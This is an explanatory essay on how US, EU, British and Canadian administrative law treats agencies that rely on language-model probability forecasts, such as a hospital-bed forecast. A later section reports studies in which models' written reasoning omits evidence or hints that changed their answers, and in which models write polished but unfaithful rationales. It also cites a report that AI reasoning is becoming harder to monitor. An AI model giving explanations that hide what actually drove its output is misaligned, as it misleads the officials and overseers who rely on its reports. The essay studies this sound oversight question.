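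The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, "at the frontiers of science". The Court also ruled for the Commission because it had described the main uncertainties in public and used the assumption for a limited purpose. The Commission had also balanced this optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one elsewhere, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site.

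In *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government*, Yellin objected to giving agencies special deference on frontier science, arguing that complex models already prevent non-specialist judges from following an agency's reasoning and that such deference does not encourage agencies to reason well.

The health department could cite *Baltimore Gas*, but the precedent is an imperfect fit because the Commission was relying on its own nuclear expertise. A department that buys a probability from a vendor, and has no staff who can judge the forecaster, is hardly making a prediction within its special expertise. It would have a better claim to deference if its epidemiologists had tested the forecaster on past epidemics and explained why they trusted it on this one.

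In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. The ruling changes little for forecasts, because the Court also said the APA still requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Court repeated that courts should be at their most deferential towards predictive judgements.

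Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must identify an agency's legal power and its limits before it considers whether the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. A more accurate forecast can't give an agency a power that Congress withheld. If the law lets the health department act against a "serious threat" to hospitals, the court will decide what that phrase means, but it will defer to a well-explained estimate of how likely the wave is.

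Judicial deference on facts may not last either. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to keep the strong version of that duty from *State Farm*. If the Court weakened it, agencies would have to explain less about any forecast, whether a person or a machine produced it.

### Applying the rules to a language model

Much of what happened in the truck case could happen with a language model. Suppose the health department runs its forecaster ten times. Nine runs average 27% and the tenth gives 55%, so the average of all ten is about 30%. If the department drops the tenth run, the forecast is 27%. Either choice may be reasonable, but if the rule is worth its cost only above 28%, the choice determines whether the forecast supports the rule. If the department didn't disclose that choice, it would be in much the same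 position as the trucking agency was with hour 17.

The same goes for the wording of the question, the instructions to the model, the data it had access to and the version used. The department made all of these choices and can explain them. It would also have to answer criticism of them. If a hospital association commented that the same forecaster gave 12% when asked the same question with different instructions, the department couldn't ignore the comment. It could follow the EPA's example in *Costle* by rerunning the forecast on the critics' terms and saying whether the result would change its decision.

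The department can't explain how the model turned all this material into a number. The trucking agency's staff chose their curve and could have justified it, but nobody at the department chose the internal settings that produced 30% rather than 20%. Publishing the model's stated rationale wouldn't reliably explain the number. The cases on agency models require agencies to explain their "assumptions and methodology". On a strict reading, no agency could ever meet that requirement if it relied on a language-model forecast.

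In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, propose a standard that an agency could meet. They derive it from older cases on mathematical models. An agency that uses a language model to make a rule would have to explain how it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it validated the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. The agency would be acting arbitrarily if it accepted, without review, the output of a tool known to make errors.

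Ascher and Lewis point out that the typical faults of language models resemble the errors in *State Farm*. A model that fails to use all of a long document may miss an important aspect of the problem, and one that produces a false fact may lead the agency to contradict its own evidence. A model that tends to agree with its user may repeat the official's own view, which is a problem for forecasts because the official might mistake the number for independent confirmation. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional, and it mainly concerns models that write rules and answer public comments. Their standard suits forecasts at least as well, because an agency can score a forecaster on past questions, which it can't do with a policy argument.

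In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that an agency may rely on an AI tool if it can show through that kind of testing that the tool performs well, and that deliberately refusing to use one that has proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary. But he thinks this justification works only for repeatable tasks. He describes asking ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone, a harmful gas in smog. It recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The EPA sets basically one such limit per pollutant, so nobody can count how often ChatGPT gets them right. The agency would still have to do its usual analysis of what each possible limit would achieve.

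The health department's forecast falls between these cases. Whether hospitals should keep a tenth of their beds free is like the ozone question, and no score can settle it. Whether they will run out of beds in January will be known by February, but the department has to make the rule before then. It can still publish how the forecaster did on earlier questions about epidemics and hospitals, and defend its view that those questions are similar enough to this one.

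The agency can also report how much the answer varies. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the same question can produce different answers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) advises agencies to ask more than once, with slightly different instructions, and to show the prompts to the officials who review the answers. The essay treats agreement between answers as a reason for more confidence, though repeated runs of one model can produce the same mistake.

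### Can an agency rule out improper factors?

Even a well-tested forecaster might use information that the agency is legally required to ignore. Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that an agency can't know exactly which factors a model used, and that an agency relying on the model's output also relies on any improper factor behind it. Salem's example is a hiring tool that Amazon built and abandoned. The tool had learned mostly from men's CVs, and it marked down any that contained the word "women's".

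Salem thinks that buying models from companies makes this worse. Commercial licences often keep the training data secret, and language models learn partly from social media, including racist posts that no official could lawfully use to justify a decision.

Courts can't see into officials' heads either. An EPA official setting an air-quality limit may consider the cost to industry, which the Clean Air Act forbids, and then write a justification that mentions only health. Since 1941, the Supreme Court has told judges not to examine officials' private reasoning unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. Courts also don't require a full account of how an agency's expert reached her judgment. An epidemiologist who tells the health department that the chance is 30% couldn't fully explain why she didn't say 25%. The court will ask what evidence she had and whether the department considered objections.

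Salem anticipates this objection and gives two answers. The first is that courts tolerate hidden human motives because government has to use people, whereas its use of AI is optional. The second is that officials work under safeguards that encourage honesty, such as an oath of office, whistleblower protections and public records laws.

The first answer isn't very convincing for forecasts. If the department stops using the forecaster, it will still need a probability, and will get one from people whose hidden influences are just as hard to rule out. The safeguards are a better argument, although most of them still apply to the staff who use the machine. An analyst who watched her manager delete the 55% run could still report it, but she couldn't report something improper inside the model.

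Using a fact to predict is also different from using it as a reason to act. Suppose the EPA's forecaster uses fuel prices to predict how much people will drive, and therefore ozone levels. The forecaster has considered economic data, but the EPA hasn't weighed industry's costs against public health. Salem's objection is much stronger when a model recommends an action or ranks people, because the recommendation or ranking may already include that kind of weighing. Race is a harder case, because using it even to predict can raise constitutional problems. The department could change the racial make-up of an area in the inputs and see whether the forecast changes, but that would detect only the influences it thought to test.

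On balance, the reply seems right for a forecast of a public event, provided the agency has tested the forecaster and makes the policy choice itself. An agency that can show neither would also have trouble defending a human adviser's forecast.

### No court has settled it yet

Recent plans for AI in US rulemaking go much further than forecasts. In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post obtained a proposal from DOGE, the unit behind the humanities grant terminations, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. DOGE promised this would save 93% of the working hours. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal for repeal, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. The expected wave of repeals hadn't appeared when they wrote. They also cite reports that senior officials at the Department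 of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules in minutes or seconds.

Current uses are more modest. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments. Former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI's help. But no US court is known to have decided whether a language-model forecast can satisfy the APA, and the 2026 ruling on the humanities grants did not decide the claim of arbitrary action.

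Courts may be slow to test this, because an agency can leave the forecast out of its explanation. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect that if a rule's published reasons hold up, a court probably won't examine how the agency used AI unless something else makes it suspicious. The health department could adopt a rule because of the 30% forecast and then justify it with last winter's admissions. Perhaps little is lost if the admissions data support the rule. But if they don't, the department is hiding its real reason, and challengers will rarely be able to prove it. They did in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected as "contrived" the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, but they had internal documents and testimony that courts don't usually let challengers obtain.

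Jones and Ünel recommend that agencies disclose the model they used and invite comments on it. Disclosure gives an agency's opponents more to challenge, however, and an agency that doesn't disclose its model will often avoid questions. Current law therefore protects the public most when an agency admits that it relied on the forecast.

These rules may not cover some of the most important forecasts. The APA's public comment requirement doesn't apply to military and foreign affairs, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the Act. If a president imposed sanctions because a machine forecast a 40% chance of war, the APA wouldn't require anyone to publish the prompt or explain the number.

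## What reasons do European, British and Canadian law require?

In the European Union, Britain and Canada, the strongest rights to an explanation mostly belong to people affected by an authority's decision in their individual case. A US agency, by contrast, must give its fullest explanation when it makes a general rule.

Suppose the regional health authority uses two machine forecasters this winter. One gives a 30% chance that the region will run out of beds, and the board cancels January's planned operations. The other gives each patient on the waiting list a probability of getting seriously worse within three months, and staff move anyone under 5% to the back of the queue. A patient moved to the back of the queue can use several laws to demand an explanation, but far fewer are available to a patient whose operation was cancelled along with everyone else's.

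### The EU's duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires the EU's institutions to state the reasons for every legal act they adopt, including general ones. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, as part of the right to good administration. The reasons must let the people affected see why the institution acted, and let a court review what it did. But EU judges expect much less for a general measure, where it is usually enough to describe the situation that led to the measure and the institution's aims.

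EU courts expect fuller reasons when an institution rejects expert advice. In 2002, in a case Pfizer brought over an antibiotic in animal feed, an EU court held that an institution may depart from its scientific committee's opinion but must give reasons at a scientific level comparable to the opinion's. If an EU agency's epidemiologists put the chance of a wave at 10% and the agency relied instead on a machine forecast of 30%, it would probably have to explain why the machine forecast deserved more trust, rather than just cite it.

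*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article about EU bodies that use AI to inform their decisions, calls the duty to give reasons a useful starting point that leaves several things unclear. It found that neither data-protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, resolved these uncertainties.

Article 41 binds only the EU's own bodies, so a regional health authority mostly answers to national law. Italy's general law on administrative procedure, for example, requires reasons for administrative measures but exempts acts of general content. An Italian authority could probably treat a region-wide cancellation as exempt.

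### When a probability is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards, which is the ground a public body will usually need.

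The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has rejected an argument similar to one an authority might make, that its software only produces a probability and a person decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, which was a forecast of whether she would repay. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

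In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

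The ruling would probably cover the waiting list if staff nearly always follow the score, even though an employee signs each letter. The health authority therefore needs to know how often staff overrule the score. They are probably drawing strongly on it if they overrule it for two patients in every 100, but hardly so if they overrule it for 40. The ruling doesn't help people affected by the bed forecast, because Article 22 applies to decisions based on processing people's own data, and the forecast is made from regional totals and doesn't evaluate any individual.

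### What the explanation must contain

A person subject to an automated decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was fine.

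An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman needed the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of other scores from the same period for comparison. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a good enough explanation, because it would not be concise and intelligible. The company must explain simply the procedure and principles it "actually applied", even if the system is complex, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The CJEU added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

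An authority can follow that suggestion even with an opaque forecaster, because staff can change one input and run the model again without understanding how it works. Suppose a patient's forecast probability of getting worse is 4%, and it rises to 9% when staff change only her age, from 60 to 75. She learns that her age affected her place in the queue. But if repeated runs on her unchanged file range from 2% to 10%, staff can't tell from a single run at 9% whether age made a difference, and the authority would have to average many runs of each version. Even then, she would know what could have changed the result but not which principles the model "actually applied". It is unclear whether the CJEU would accept such an explanation for a language model.

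The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or the data-protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret.

### A secret risk model in the Netherlands

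Governments also keep models secret for their own reasons. The Dutch state used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit and tax fraud. It could combine 17 categories of government data, and it produced risk reports on people worth investigating. A report could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person it was about.

Civil-rights groups and a trade-union federation sued the state, claiming that SyRI was a dragnet that used data mining and self-learning software. The state replied that it only compared existing files using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court, in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), wrote that it could not check the state's account because the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. The state had withheld them because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid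 detection.

The judges relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. Article 8 protects private life and allows a state to interfere with it only when necessary and proportionate. The court could not conclude that SyRI met this test, because nobody outside could inspect the model and the law offered no compensating safeguards. In its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

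The state lost because it had to justify using SyRI and kept too much of the system secret to do so. The reasoning suggests that a state could keep part of a model secret if, for example, an independent inspector examined it in private. But the claimants could demand a justification only because SyRI interfered with people's private lives. A forecast of total bed numbers doesn't interfere with anyone's private life, so Article 8 would not stop a health authority from keeping that model secret.

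### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an official makes the final decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for organisations that use AI, contrasts it with the GDPR's narrower rule on solely automated decisions.

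The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A system that ranks patients for surgery might well qualify, but a regional bed forecast almost certainly doesn't.

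The EU changed several of the Act's deadlines in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates that matter for this right are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules that make Annex III systems "high-risk", and the duties attached to them |
| 2 August 2030 | The final deadline for public authorities' older systems |

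FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from a privacy think tank, confirms that the amendment did not change the general date. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right formally exists already. It may have no practical effect until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules on which systems are high-risk don't apply before then. An authority that puts a system into service before that date and never significantly changes its design may have until August 2030 to comply.

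### Britain

Unlike Article 296, British law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, confirms this in the lecture *AI and Public Law*. A statute can create such a duty, and courts will usually require reasons for decisions that resemble a judge's, and for others if fairness demands it. The leading case is *Doody* (1993), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the home secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences why he had set their minimum terms.

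In the same year, the High Court refused to make a funding council explain why it had given a dental institute a low research rating. The judges noted that a duty to give reasons can burden officials, make a divided panel pretend to agree, and force people to put into words judgements they can't fully express. An authority that uses an opaque forecaster could also argue that it can't fully express the reasons for a judgement, but its excuse is weaker because it can at least test the forecaster and report the results.

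An authority that must give reasons can't normally replace them later with better ones. Sales thinks courts could be more flexible where an automated system can't give reasons immediately. But he wants courts to examine later reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official can't explain why the system reached its result.

Judges can examine how an authority reached its decision even when it has no duty to give reasons. In *Tameside* (1976), for example, the House of Lords held that an education secretary had no good basis for ordering a newly elected council to carry out its predecessors' plan to abolish selective schools. Lord Diplock wrote that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Courts leave authorities a lot of freedom over how much to investigate, but a board might still fail this test if it cancelled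 a month of operations without asking whether anyone had tested its forecaster on epidemics.

Equality law can require more. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition. The force had not tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The judges understood the commercial reasons for that secrecy but held that the force still had to meet its own legal duty. The same duty applies to general policies, so a health authority might have to check whether its bed forecasts are less accurate for hospitals in certain communities.

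A court can also cancel a decision as irrational if its reasoning contains a serious error of method. In 2018 the High Court struck down a cut in legal aid fees because the government had relied on a badly flawed statistical estimate of rising costs. Sales expects claimants to challenge automated systems on this ground, using expert witnesses. He warns that they will struggle to collect the technical evidence within the short time limits.

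Sales also suggests that judges should check whether the official considered if the inputs are relevant, how accurate the system is in live use, what it leaves out, and how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction. He was mainly discussing decisions about individuals, but the list suits a bed forecast well. For example, the board ought to know if the forecaster had no information about a doctors' strike planned for January.

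If an authority consults the public, it may have to share its model. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which judged whether medicines were worth their cost to the NHS, gave the drug company Eisai a read-only copy of the spreadsheet behind its guidance on an Alzheimer's drug. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to provide a version that the company could run with its own assumptions. This is close to the American ruling on the truck-crash model, but it applies only when an authority holds a consultation, and one that has a few days to prepare for an epidemic may not have to.

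Lastly, an authority must make its own decision. In 1970 a court overturned a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel, because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. A health board may have a policy of cancelling operations when the forecast passes 20%, but it must be willing to consider exceptions.

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions about individuals with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, if they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records, so they would still affect the waiting-list score. British judges may take account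 of the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

### Canada

Canadian courts concentrate on the reasons an authority gave. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ruling that let Alexander Vavilov, the Toronto-born son of two Russian spies, keep his citizenship. The Court also restated how judges should review official decisions. Judges normally ask whether a decision is reasonable, starting with the decision-maker's own reasons, which must be transparent, intelligible and justified. The more a decision affects someone's life, the better the reasons must be.

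Not every decision needs written reasons. But McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to Reasons First*, a law firm's account of a 2026 appeal about Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, explains that the record must still show a coherent chain of analysis. Judges can't fill in missing steps, and an official generally can't supply them afterwards in a sworn statement.

This applies to technical decisions as well. The Federal Court ordered Canada's pesticide regulator to reconsider its renewal of a weedkiller containing glyphosate. According to JD Supra's *Federal Court Orders Review of PMRA Decision Renewing Glyphosate Pesticide*, the court noted that a regulator has to demonstrate its expertise to earn deference. A health department that bought a forecast would have trouble demonstrating expertise if its file contained only the predicted number. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges can also review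 general regulations for reasonableness. Judges often have to infer the reasoning from background documents, and they don't assess whether the policy is good.

Canadian judges have shown less interest in the software used to help produce the reasons. Immigration officers use a program called Chinook to process visa applications. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* describes the *Haghshenas* case, in which an applicant argued that AI had contributed to the refusal of a work permit. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that its reasonableness did not depend on whether anyone had used AI.

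Chinook can also give officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they adapt to the applicant. In *Mehrara* (2024), applicants complained that the government hadn't explained how the officer had used the program. The judge held that a case like theirs was not the place to get that information, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Torkin Manes concludes from several such cases that speculation about AI is not enough to overturn a decision. But applicants can't easily offer more than speculation without the information the government holds.

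The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making partly makes up for this. It covers systems that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it and give people a meaningful explanation of decisions about them. A person must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels. But the directive is an internal policy, and it doesn't cover national security systems.

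### Decisions about everyone

If the health authority had to follow all these laws at once, its two forecasts would get very different treatment:

| Law | Patient moved to the back of the queue | Region-wide cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies if staff draw strongly on the score | Doesn't apply |
| AI Act, Article 86 | May apply, in practice from 2027 or later | Doesn't apply |
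| UK common law | Reasons if fairness requires them | Reasons rarely required, but a court can review inquiry and rationality |
| UK data-protection law | Safeguards if no person is meaningfully involved | Doesn't apply |
| Canadian reasonableness review | Starts from the reasons given | Looks for reasoning in the record |
| Canadian directive | Requires an explanation | Probably doesn't apply |

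Courts may scrutinise a forecast even less when it supports a budget or a public warning. British judges are very reluctant to second-guess how a government divides its money. A warning doesn't require anyone to act, so there may be no binding decision to challenge. In the EU, a private person can rarely challenge a general EU law directly, even if its stated reasons are poor.

This arrangement is defensible because someone whom an authority singles out may have no other protection, while thousands of people who dislike a policy can organise and vote. Giving each of them a separate explanation would also be unmanageable. But MPs can question a forecast only if they know about it, and patients waiting for new hips do not have much political influence. An error in the bed forecast would also harm far more people than an error in one patient's score.

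### Are the existing standards enough?

Some scholars think judges can manage with existing law. *Vavilov and Generative AI* argues that Canadian courts could accept even a decision made by AI, if the stated reasons met the standard that courts apply to human decisions. The opposing view is that such a decision would still be unreasonable because its true basis is an opaque technical process. Sales wants courts to adapt established principles case by case, though he thinks Parliament is better placed to decide where automation is inappropriate.

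Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares several countries' laws and finds that automation is changing the old guarantees and that new standards are emerging. The main new standards are human oversight and traceability, which means that others can later reconstruct how an authority used a system. For instance, a 2025 Italian law requires public authorities to make the workings of their AI understandable and its use traceable.

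The defenders of existing law are right that the old tests are sensible. A judge doesn't need a new legal principle to ask whether a board checked its forecaster's track record. But the Dutch judges had a good test, proportionality, and couldn't verify the facts they needed to apply it. Giving judges that evidence is a good reason to require traceability, even if the tests stay the same.

The Italian duty would add most for general decisions, where few people have a right to demand an explanation. As Ferrari Zumbini describes it, the duty isn't limited to decisions about individuals, so it might cover the forecast behind a region-wide cancellation. Human oversight would add less there, because the board already makes that decision itself and can be fully in charge without knowing whether 30% is a good estimate.

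## Can the explanation a model writes count as the authority's reasons?

A health board that has to explain why it cancelled January's operations could paste in the clear paragraph that the machine forecaster produced with its 30% forecast, instead of writing its own. Suppose the paragraph's explanation is that flu admissions have doubled in two weeks, a fifth of the region's nurses are off sick, and hospitals overflowed in two of the last three winters that began this way.

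If those facts are correct and the forecast would have been lower without them, the rationale is sound. If only 8% of nurses are off sick, the rationale is false, although 30% may still be a good estimate. The facts could also be true but have had no effect on the forecast. Perhaps the forecaster found an article in which an expert gave 30%, and would have repeated that figure however many nurses were at work. A board member can check the sickness figure by ringing the staffing office, but can't tell from the rationale whether the facts in it affected the forecast.

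Even a sound explanation from the model supports only the probability, so the board must still justify its decision to cancel. The cause of the probability, the model's explanation of it and the authority's justification for its decision are separate, and the legal duty to give reasons falls on the authority.

### Does the rationale show what moved the number?

One way to test whether a model's explanation reflects what drives its forecast is to remove a piece of evidence and see whether both change. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a small language model trained for forecasting. For 354 questions that came with news articles, they removed one article at a time and compared the new forecasts and reasoning with the originals. In 460 cases, the removal moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of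 those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated runs of the same question.

The comparison measured how similar the texts were overall, so it could have missed a small but important change of wording. Still, a reader of those 107 explanations would have been unlikely to notice that an article had mattered.

The model's explanations disclosed planted evidence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of them, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12. This is a mixed result for a health board, because an explanation can accurately identify the article a forecast relied on even when that article is fake.

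Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model from the same family answer without any written reasoning. On 67% of the main test questions it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. This suggests that the model often reaches its answer before it writes the steps, and that a reader shouldn't treat them as a record of how it got there. The explanations could still be correct, just as a doctor can recognise measles at once and then explain the diagnosis correctly.

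Other kinds of question give similar results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other texts, lists this among experiments in which models used cues that their explanations left out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are now old, but newer models are not clearly easier to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, partly by reading their reasoning, are weakening.

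The explanation for a forecast is also harder to check than a mathematical proof, because there is no single correct way to arrive at a probability such as 30%. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examined models whose training data included the outcomes of certain events, but which were told to forecast those events as if it didn't. The models trained most heavily to reason wrote the cleanest-looking explanations, but their results differed most from those of models whose training data really didn't include the outcomes. An official who tests a model on last winter's epidemic could therefore read a careful argument from November's evidence when the forecast actually came from training data about January.

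Fluency doesn't show that an explanation gives the real reasons for a forecast either. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that models' short arguments for and against an answer, each written to make its case "no matter what", swayed people's judgement of how plausible the answer was. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorted 1,456 rationales for football forecasts by whether they mentioned factors such as injuries and recent form, but warns that mentioning a factor does not show that the factor influenced the forecast.

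The health authority can run the removal test itself. If the average forecast stays at 30% without the nurses' sickness figures, the board shouldn't tell the public that staff sickness drove it.

### Do the forecasts at least fit together?

An authority can also test the forecaster's numbers without knowing the outcome or reading any explanation. The probability that hospitals will overflow and the probability that they won't must add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst asks for each in a separate session, and the forecaster gives 15% for the first and 75% for the second. The second answer implies a 25% chance of overflowing. Since the authority's threshold for cancelling operations is 20%, its decision would depend on which question the analyst asked.

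Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten tests of this kind. For example, a forecaster should give the same probability when a question is reworded, and should never rate "a flu wave and a strike" as more likely than "a flu wave". They measured each failure by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at the forecaster's odds. In one test, the probabilities of two opposite outcomes should add up to 100%. If they add up to 90%, the gambler can pay 90p for a pair of bets, one of which must pay £1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed this test on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. An inconsistency counted as a failure only if it was at least about as bad as giving two opposite outcomes 50% and 60%.

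Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related outcomes for a share price the next day. Someone betting against a model's answers could lock in a profit of about 0.2p to 20p per pound staked, depending on the model. In further tests on the most consistent model, irrelevant remarks in the question made its answers less consistent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. These included remarks that the user's phone battery was at 70% and that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%". An analyst who adds to a question that the board is very worried about January may also be changing the forecast.

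Averaging several runs barely helped, because 95% of that model's answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 outcomes in one query removed nearly all the inconsistency. A model can therefore easily pass the test just because the questions were asked together, so an authority that wants an informative result should ask them in separate sessions.

Forecasters that pass more of these tests tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models, the ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by Brier score, although the scores were close together. But Paleka and colleagues found that the link depended on the test. Consistency about conditional probabilities (how likely a strike is if a wave comes, for instance) was associated with higher accuracy on both their sets of questions, while passing the test of opposites was associated with lower accuracy on one of them. Adjusting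 a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the tests, including the test of opposites, so failing is more informative than passing. If a model gives an event a 15% chance and its opposite a 75% chance, at least one answer is wrong. If it gives 15% and 85%, it passes, but both answers could still be badly wrong. The board can't tell from either pair whether the accompanying explanation is true.

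### Building the number from visible parts

A designer can make the forecaster calculate its number from parts that anyone can see, instead of testing an explanation afterwards. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called AuditForecast. A language model first looks for a suitable statistical model, collects the data for it, and calculates a base probability. The language model then searches for relevant facts that the statistical model leaves out, and merges any that have the same cause to avoid double counting. It gives each remaining fact a multiplier, above 1 if the fact makes the event more likely and below 1 if less likely.

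The multipliers apply to the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. One published example is a forecast of whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They stood at $296.71, and a standard model of share prices gave a 23.6% chance, or odds of about 0.31. The language model set multipliers of 0.85 for a weak market overnight, 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 and fallen back, and 1.12 for Apple's strong results. Multiplying all four numbers gives odds of about 0.23, or a probability of 19%, and the shares closed below $300.

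Cao and colleagues tested the method on live questions about share prices, cryptocurrencies, sport and entertainment, all of which had answers within a week. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it had better Brier scores than an ordinary agent that searched the web and then chose a number, and better scores than the prices on betting markets:

| Source of questions | Number | Ordinary agent | Market prices | AuditForecast |
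|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| FutureX | 49 | 0.127 | not given | 0.092 |

Two cheaper models also improved on every set, though both still did worse than the market on Kalshi. Showing the working did not reduce accuracy here, which weakens the argument that a public body must choose between a good forecast and one it can explain. The evidence doesn't cover epidemics or wars, where a suitable statistical model may not exist and the outcome may be months away.

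For the health authority, the base probability might be 20%, based on past winters with similar admissions, which gives odds of 0.25. If the forecaster multiplies those odds by 2 for a new flu variant and by 0.86 for a good vaccination campaign, the probability becomes 30%. The authority's epidemiologist may think the factor for the variant should be only 1.1. The forecast then falls to 19%, just under the threshold, and the board knows exactly which disagreement its decision depends on. A patients' group could make the same challenge, much as the Sierra Club made the EPA rerun its coal model.

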